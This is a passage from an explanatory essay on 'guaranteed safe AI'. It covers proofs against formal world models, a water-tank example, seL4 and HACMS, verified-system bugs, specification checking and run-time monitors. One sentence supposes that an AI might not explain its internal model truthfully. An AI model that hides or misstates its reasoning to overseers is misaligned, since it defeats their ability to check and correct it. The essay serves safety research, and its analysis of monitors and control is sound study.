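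Suppose such a system has three theories about the tank's valve. It assigns probability 0.7 to the valve shutting at once, 0.2 to a one-minute delay and 0.1 to a two-minute delay. The plant's records then show the water rising for a minute after an order to shut. This rules out the first theory, and the other two keep their ratio of two to one, so their probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3. With the original controller, which fills the tank whenever the level is 90 litres or less, a one-minute delay brings the water to exactly 100 litres and a two-minute delay brings it to 105. The system therefore puts the chance of an overflow at 1/3 and blocks the controller, without knowing which theory is true or asking an engineer.

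However, none of the three theories includes rain, so the system would continue to leave the roof out of account until rain affected the records or the system generated that possibility itself. An expert's published models are useful as a check, since a system that gives a well-tested model almost no weight has probably learned something wrong. Exact probabilities also can't be computed for a realistic number of theories, so neural networks would have to estimate them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the estimates to improve with more training.

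In an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one commenter doubted that the probabilities would add much. The commenter argued that researchers can already train several neural networks and see where they disagree, and that a Bayesian system is not guaranteed to identify when it is uncertain in an unfamiliar situation. The commenter thought the hard and useful part was producing theories people could understand well enough to see whether they predicted harm.

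Another participant answered that neural networks often make confident mistakes outside their training data because they learn one pattern and miss others that fit equally well, and that a system that tracked all the plausible theories should do better. The participant added that small groups of networks had not helped much in practice, and conceded that the advantages of a Bayesian method would remain speculative until there was a specific algorithm to examine. The proposal could save experts a great deal of time, but somebody would still have to recognise harm in a theory that no human had written.

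*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn their models by acting. Each agent would improve its predictions while building a simpler, symbolic version of its model that a computer could use in proofs. Researchers measured the error introduced by this kind of simplification in earlier work that the paper cites. Agents could learn a valve's ordinary behaviour this way without an engineer's help. They couldn't safely learn about rare disasters by causing them, so for those they would still need people who knew what could go wrong.

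### Proofs from physics

In 2023 Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed basing safety proofs on physics. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that engineers would start with simple devices such as sensors, memory chips and processors, prove from physics that each met its specification, and combine them into larger systems with proofs of their own. Hackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware, which an ordinary proof about software doesn't cover.

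The laws of physics are far better tested than any specialist's opinion about valves, but a model of a whole machine in terms of elementary particles would be impossibly large. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore build it in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. The laws of physics also don't specify which valve the plant bought or how worn it is. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in medicine, where a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

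How much experts have to model depends on how a specification is worded. For example, Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If biologists supply a list of forbidden sequences, the proof only has to show that the machine will never make anything on the list, and the engineers need no model of the human body. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a much more demanding DNA example, in which the AI must show that the risk from any given sequence is below a set limit. That requires someone to model how molecules cause disease.

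The list looks like the more practical choice for now. Like MYCIN's rules, it records experts' conclusions without their reasons and handles unforeseen cases poorly. A machine could provably obey the list and still make a dangerous new virus. Biologists could list the permitted sequences instead, which would stop the new virus but also any useful sequence they had not yet approved.

### Can anyone model people and societies?

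Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because its builders must still convince everyone that it matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. The talk adds that some of the systems to be modeled are poorly understood. For example, biologists can't yet say what much of the DNA in the human body does.

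Other critics add that nobody has this kind of proof for the drones and cars already in use, although it would be worth a lot of money. They see the greatest difficulty in dangers that involve people. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone, a modeller would have to know who will read it and what they will do with it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a much more sympathetic source, lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but calls them challenging to construct.

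Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of the objection about people. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that was both readable and highly accurate, and say that such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. To avoid predicting what people will do, they propose a nondeterministic model, which lists everything a person might do without assigning probabilities. The proof has to work for every possibility on the list.

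Suppose visitors can pour water into the tank by hand, at up to 3 litres a minute. The modeller doesn't need to know the visitors' habits, because the model can allow any amount from 0 to 3 litres in any minute. But the level can now rise while the valve is shut, so no control program can guarantee that the tank won't overflow. The owner could fit a locked lid to prevent this. The proof would then depend on the lid, which is much easier to model than the visitors.

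Nondeterminism is therefore useful where engineers can restrict what people can do. It helps less in a hospital, where patients and staff can't be excluded from the system because its purpose is to treat patients. A model that allowed for everything a nurse might do would be correct, but probably no treatment could be shown to be safe under it.

A commenter in the online discussion made the same criticism with an example from computer security. A cautious world model helps only if it can distinguish safe code from code with an undiscovered security hole. If it can't, the gatekeeper must block both, and nobody can run any programs. The commenter thought that a model that could do this would need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI it was checking, and that people were very unlikely to build one by hand, even with vast help from AI.

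The reply was that a world model only has to predict what matters to the specification. Engineers can show that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a certain size without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove that a code is unbreakable, under stated assumptions, without modelling its users. A proof that an AI never sends messages outside an approved channel might likewise need only a modest model. The critic answered that almost anything can affect the variables that matter. Both points are fair, and which one applies depends on the specification. Isolating the approved channel excludes most outside influences, but there is no obvious way to exclude them if the specification is that nobody comes to harm.

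Dalrymple and colleagues offer three more general replies. One is that models should include their own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model supports only a weaker guarantee. This makes the guarantee more accurate, but somebody has to estimate how likely the model is to be wrong.

They also argue that an AI capable of carrying out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is reasonable, but an accurate model inside an AI's neural network is no use to a plant engineer who can't read it, and the AI might have reasons not to explain it truthfully.

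Dalrymple and colleagues' broadest reply is that every way of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. Hatfield-Dodds's alternative also depends on someone thinking of the right dangers, and a test depends on the assumption that real use will resemble it. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if nobody can model the world accurately enough to guarantee some form of safety, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means. This claim is too strong if "ensure" includes ordinary good evidence, which can be reliable even when the explanation behind it is false, as with low glucose in meningitis. However, such evidence covers only familiar cases, and a powerful AI may create situations nobody has seen before.

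## How can anyone tell whether a formal world model is right?

A proof can't show whether a world model is right, because every proof assumes the model. A model can be consistent, run without errors and support a valid proof while leaving out something that later causes an accident. Checking the model requires evidence from outside the proof, such as measurements, attacks on the finished system, or a review by a domain expert.

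### An omission no verifier can see

In the water tank proof, *x*ₜ stands for the amount of water, and the controller opens the valve when *x*ₜ is 90 litres or less. A real controller has only a reading from a sensor, such as a float. The modeller used *x*ₜ for both the amount and the reading, and so made the unstated assumption that the float is always right.

Suppose the float jams at 80 litres. The controller keeps the valve open, the water reaches 100 litres after four minutes, and the tank then overflows. The proof is still valid, and no verifier could have detected this failure because the model doesn't include the float.

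The modeller could instead give the reading its own symbol, *y*ₜ, and have the controller respond to that. The proof would then fail, because nothing in the model connects the reading with the water. To repair the proof, the modeller would have to add the line *y*ₜ = *x*ₜ, and an engineer could then ask whether floats ever jam. A verifier can therefore expose a missing assumption about something in the model, but it cannot detect that the model leaves out part of the world.

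### What a guarantee is worth if the model may be wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how far possible errors in a world model weaken a guarantee. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps, and at each step the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. It then has a probability of at least 1 − ε of being right at that step, and multiplying over all the steps gives:

P(the guarantee holds) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

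If each step of the tank model lasts a minute, the formula gives these results:

| Period | Steps (*n*) | ε | Guarantee holds with probability at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 17 hours | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.37 |
| Just under 17 hours | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.99 |
| One year | 525,600 | 0.00001 | 0.005 |

These are minimum figures, since the tank may stay dry even when the model is wrong. But the multiplication is valid only if ε is the probability of an error at a step given no earlier errors. Suppose exactly one error occurs in every 1,000 minutes, at a random minute. Each minute has an error probability of 0.001, but the model is certain to be wrong at some point in that time, so the guaranteed minimum could be zero.

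Dalrymple and colleagues offer the formula as a very simple example and don't explain how to find ε. It could perhaps be estimated from the plant's records. If the model makes no errors in *N* independent steps, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that ε is below about 3/*N*. Showing that ε is at most 0.00001 would take 300,000 minutes of correct predictions, or about seven months. In general, a 99 per cent guarantee needs error-free records about 300 times as long as the period it covers, so a one-year guarantee would need about 300 years of records. Even then, the estimate would apply only if the new controller ran the plant much as people had run it.

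Experts could estimate ε instead, but they would have to estimate the chance that they had forgotten something. Most of the experts in Cooke's studies were poorly calibrated even on questions from their own fields.

### Where verified systems went wrong

Software that researchers have already proved correct shows where such assumptions fail in practice. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research programs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers, so that a service can continue if one of them crashes. Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested the code and found 16 bugs:

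| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Shim layer" connecting the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Chapar relied on a dependable network but used a method of sending messages that can lose or duplicate them |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification let a server carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the proving program crashed, IronFleet's tools could report that any program had passed |
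| Protocols that keep the copies consistent | 0 | None |

The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs, and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, which are hard to get right. They counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems in real use. Verification had evidently worked on the parts it covered. Most of the faults came from false assumptions about networks, disks and memory, and those assumptions play the same role in these proofs as a world model. The study covered only three prototypes, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

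The IronFleet case resembles the jammed float. Its server ignored duplicate requests, which matters if the request is to add one to a counter. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap, and that the relevant standard of correctness, as they understood it, didn't require the server to ignore duplicates. Two groups of specialists had read the same technical term differently, and no proof could settle which meaning users would expect.

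Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that looks for such gaps by disabling parts of a program at random. If the altered program still meets the specification, the specification may be incomplete. For example, a tank controller altered so that it never opened the valve would still pass, because the specification allows the tank to stay empty.

### seL4 and HACMS

The strongest evidence for verification comes from seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system), and from DARPA's HACMS programme, which used it in vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and that proving them correct took 11 person-years and 480,000 lines of proof.

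At the start of HACMS, professional testers had six weeks and the full source code for several vehicles, and they took over a small quadcopter in flight. Researchers then replaced much of its software and proved that the new version had certain properties, such as ignoring any message without valid credentials. Sixteen months into the programme, the testers had another six weeks and could not break in.

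In the next phase, seL4 divided one of the quadcopter's computers into two sections. The testers received full control of the section that ran the camera software but could not break out of it. When they attacked during a flight, they destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. The programme's Boeing helicopter also withstood the tests.

Launchbury and Richards worked at DARPA, so they had reason to present the programme favourably, but the testers' job was to make it fail. The attacks also tested whether the proofs' assumptions held on a real machine, which the proofs themselves could not show.

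The HACMS guarantees held only if the hardware worked and attackers could not touch the vehicle. One proof showed that the quadcopter would eventually act on every valid message it received, but an enemy could still jam the radio. People had also designed almost everything the proofs described, including the message format, whereas someone modelling a hospital or an ecosystem has no such design to work from.

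Fisher and colleagues also describe CompCert, a verified compiler, which translates programs written in C into machine instructions. In 2011 other researchers reported 325 bugs they had found in C compilers by random testing, including some in CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in a part that nobody had verified and in its model of the hardware. The researchers found errors in the middle part of every other compiler they tested, but no such errors in CompCert's, which the proof covered. The hardware model was the closest thing CompCert had to a world model. The proof assumed that this model was correct, and testing exposed mistakes in it.

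### Specifications that allow too much

Like world models, specifications can be wrong in ways a proof can't reveal. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) is named for the problem of translating what a user informally wants into specifications a computer can check. For example, a user who asks a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could want one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or only the numbers that appear once (1, 3, 4). Both readings are easy to formalise, and only the user knows which is right.

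Lahiri proposes testing specifications with examples. A good specification should accept a correct result and reject an altered version of it. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements two lists share. It required that everything in the answer appear in both lists, and that nothing appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty answer satisfies it even when the lists share elements. Automated tests found this omission and other mistakes the reviewers had missed.

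*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives a more extreme example. A language model wrote a specification for a function that swaps uppercase and lowercase letters and leaves other characters unchanged. The verifier accepted it, even though the specification allowed any result for most inputs. The verifier also accepted a specification with no requirements.

Such failures may be uncommon on simple tasks. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports that 97.4 per cent of 188 machine-written specifications matched the descriptions of short programming problems. A language model had approved seven incorrect specifications, and random testing caught two of them.

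The user is the final authority on a specification, but not on a world model. If a plant engineer is wrong about how fast a tank's valve closes, measurements can show it.

### Do human reviewers notice the errors?

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can judge formal specifications by reading them. They showed 62 people rules for robots playing capture the flag and asked whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. Participants could answer that every such plan would win, that some would lose, or that no plan could obey the rules.

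On average, participants were right 45 per cent of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved every one would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants tended to approve, and when a specification allowed the robots to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Those familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Putting the rules into English made no significant difference, though participants preferred it.

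The specifications did not come from language models, most participants had no training in formal methods, and the task was new to all of them. A plant engineer reviewing a familiar valve should do better. But the participants' tendency to approve is worrying for any audit, because the errors that matter make a dangerous system look safe.

More selective help may work better than a plain translation. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied about 200 bugs in code from each of two language models. They translated the code into very precise English and found that more than 80 per cent of the bugs were visible in the translation. The two programmers who judged whether each bug was visible had also seen the test results and error messages, so they knew that something was wrong. Nearly half of the visible bugs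 arose because the original request had left something out and the language model had guessed.

Yuan and colleagues then built a system that marks suspicious lines and asks the user specific questions about them. The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 29–73 per cent to 65–94 per cent, depending on the language model and the task. The system finds suspicious lines by comparing the code with the request, so it is less likely to help with a danger missing from both.

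### Auditing 10,000 components

Suppose experts have to audit a model of a power grid or hospital with 10,000 components, each of them one equation or rule. No published review rate exists for such models, so the times in this table are assumptions:

| Work | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Checking each component against its source | two experts, 15 minutes each | 5,000 |
| Settling disagreements | one component in ten, an hour with both experts | 2,000 |
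| Checking direct links between components | five per component, one expert, 5 minutes each | 4,167 |
| Total | | about 11,200 |

At 1,600 working hours a year, this is seven person-years. For comparison, the Unilever specialists who reviewed questions for an ontology took about 14 seconds on each. At that speed, one person could review 10,000 components in 39 hours, but could hardly check any of them against a drawing or a measurement.

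The total is of the same order as the 11 person-years it took to prove seL4 correct. AI can now do much of the proving, so the experts' review may become the larger part of the work. The experts would also have to review changes to the model. If half of it changed every year, as half of XCON's rules did, this would take about 5,600 hours a year.

The audit would still miss some errors. If 2.6 per cent of the components were wrong, as in the programming specifications, the model would start with 260 errors. Two experts who each caught 80 per cent of them, independently of each other, would leave about 10. If they had the same training and missed the same errors, 52 would remain.

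The table also leaves out the search for links that nobody has listed, such as a leaking roof that rusts a valve. A system with 10,000 components has almost 50 million possible pairs, and spending one minute on each would take more than 800,000 hours. Experts therefore have to choose where to look, and other kinds of checks can help them choose.

### Generated examples and counterexamples

A model checker is a program that searches through the behaviour a formal model allows. If it finds a sequence of events that breaks the specification, it prints the sequence as a counterexample. *Specula* (2026) describes how AI-written formal models of 48 software systems were used to find 249 bugs, 200 of them through model checking. Developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs reported to them. Their confirmation matters because a counterexample could also come from a mistake in the model.

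Experts can also judge examples instead of formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user only has to say whether a particular sequence of events is acceptable and, where possible, answer questions in ordinary language. Each answer rules out every candidate specification that conflicts with it. Lahiri describes a similar system, TiCoder, in which the user answers questions about inputs on which candidate programs give different results. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent.

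Showing experts what a world model rules out is a useful check. A program could ask the plant engineer, "Can the water rise while the valve is shut?" In the original tank model it can't, but the question might prompt the engineer to think of rain, visitors with buckets or a slow valve. Examples like this can expose false claims about quantities in the model, but they can't reveal a jammed float if the model has no separate symbol for the reading.

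### Comparing independent models

Two teams could model the same plant without consulting each other, and a solver could look for cases where their predictions differ. Any difference shows that at least one model is wrong or that the teams meant different things. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both teams may have made the same mistake. If each team has a 10 per cent chance of missing a hazard, both will miss it 1 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but up to 10 per cent of the time if they rely on the same manual.

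Language models often make the same mistakes as one another. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, asked a model for 30 specifications of a program that finds the last place in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or returns −1 if there is no such place. Five specifications were correct. Eight shared the same error, which allowed −1 even when the list contained such a place, so choosing the most common version would have selected a wrong one.

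Dai and colleagues reduced the problem by making the language model write each specification in two formal languages. They designed the languages to differ so much in structure that the model could not simply copy its first answer into the second. They accepted a specification only if a solver proved the two versions equivalent. The share of accepted specifications that were correct was 12 per cent higher than with the best of three simpler methods on one set of programming problems, and 43 per cent higher on another. The method still can't supply a fact missing from the original description, such as a leak in the roof that nobody mentioned.

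### Predicting held-out data

Engineers can test a model on held-out data, records that nobody used to build it. This can reveal errors whose cause no one has thought of, as in the example of the slow valve and the plant's log.

Software developers do something similar when they compare a formal specification with records of a running program. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes using this method alongside others on a system already in service. The work uncovered serious bugs, which the developers fixed before the bugs affected any users.

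Held-out data can't test conditions that never occurred, and they are only as accurate as the sensors. A jammed float would keep reading 80 litres while the valve was open, and this would be consistent with the tank model, which limits how fast the water can rise but doesn't require it to rise. A second sensor of a different type would expose the fault.

### Conservative overapproximation

Conservative overapproximation means allowing for more than is likely to happen. A proof then still holds if the model's errors are within the margin, though the method doesn't detect errors. If the model allows the valve *d* minutes to close, the controller must stop filling once the level is above 100 − 5(*d* + 1) litres. For a two-minute delay, that is 85 litres, as before. Allowing ten minutes lowers the limit to 45 litres, and allowing 19 means the controller can open the valve only when the tank is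 empty.

A wide margin therefore makes the tank less useful. It also protects only against the kinds of error the modeller has allowed for. A large allowance for errors in the valve does not protect against a jammed float, because the controller will keep signalling the valve to open.

### Monitoring while the system runs

Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to audit the relevant parts of a world model or monitor them at run time. A monitor compares the model's predictions with measurements while the system operates, and switches the system to a safer mode when they differ. HACMS researchers added a simpler monitor to the quadcopter. It overrode the other software if the vehicle was about to leave a permitted area, whether because of an attack or a programming error, so nobody had to predict the cause.

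A monitor could make the guarantee much stronger. Suppose the tank model is wrong with probability 0.001 each minute, but a monitor catches 99 per cent of these errors in time to prevent an overflow. Only the errors it misses still matter, so the effective value of ε falls to 0.00001, and the minimum probability of staying safe for 1,000 minutes rises from 0.37 to 0.99.

The engineers would have to justify the 99 per cent figure, but they could measure part of it by causing faults on purpose. They could jam the float, slow the valve or pour in water, and see whether the monitor reacted soon enough. A monitor that relied on the same float would fail when the float was jammed. One that detected the problem at 99 litres would be too late if the valve took two minutes to close.

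Monitoring also requires a safe mode that the system can switch to. Shutting off the water is usually harmless, but a hospital can't stop treating its patients while someone corrects the model. If a single action, such as making a dangerous virus, can do irreversible harm, an alarm afterwards is too late, so people have to find the error in the model before the system acts.
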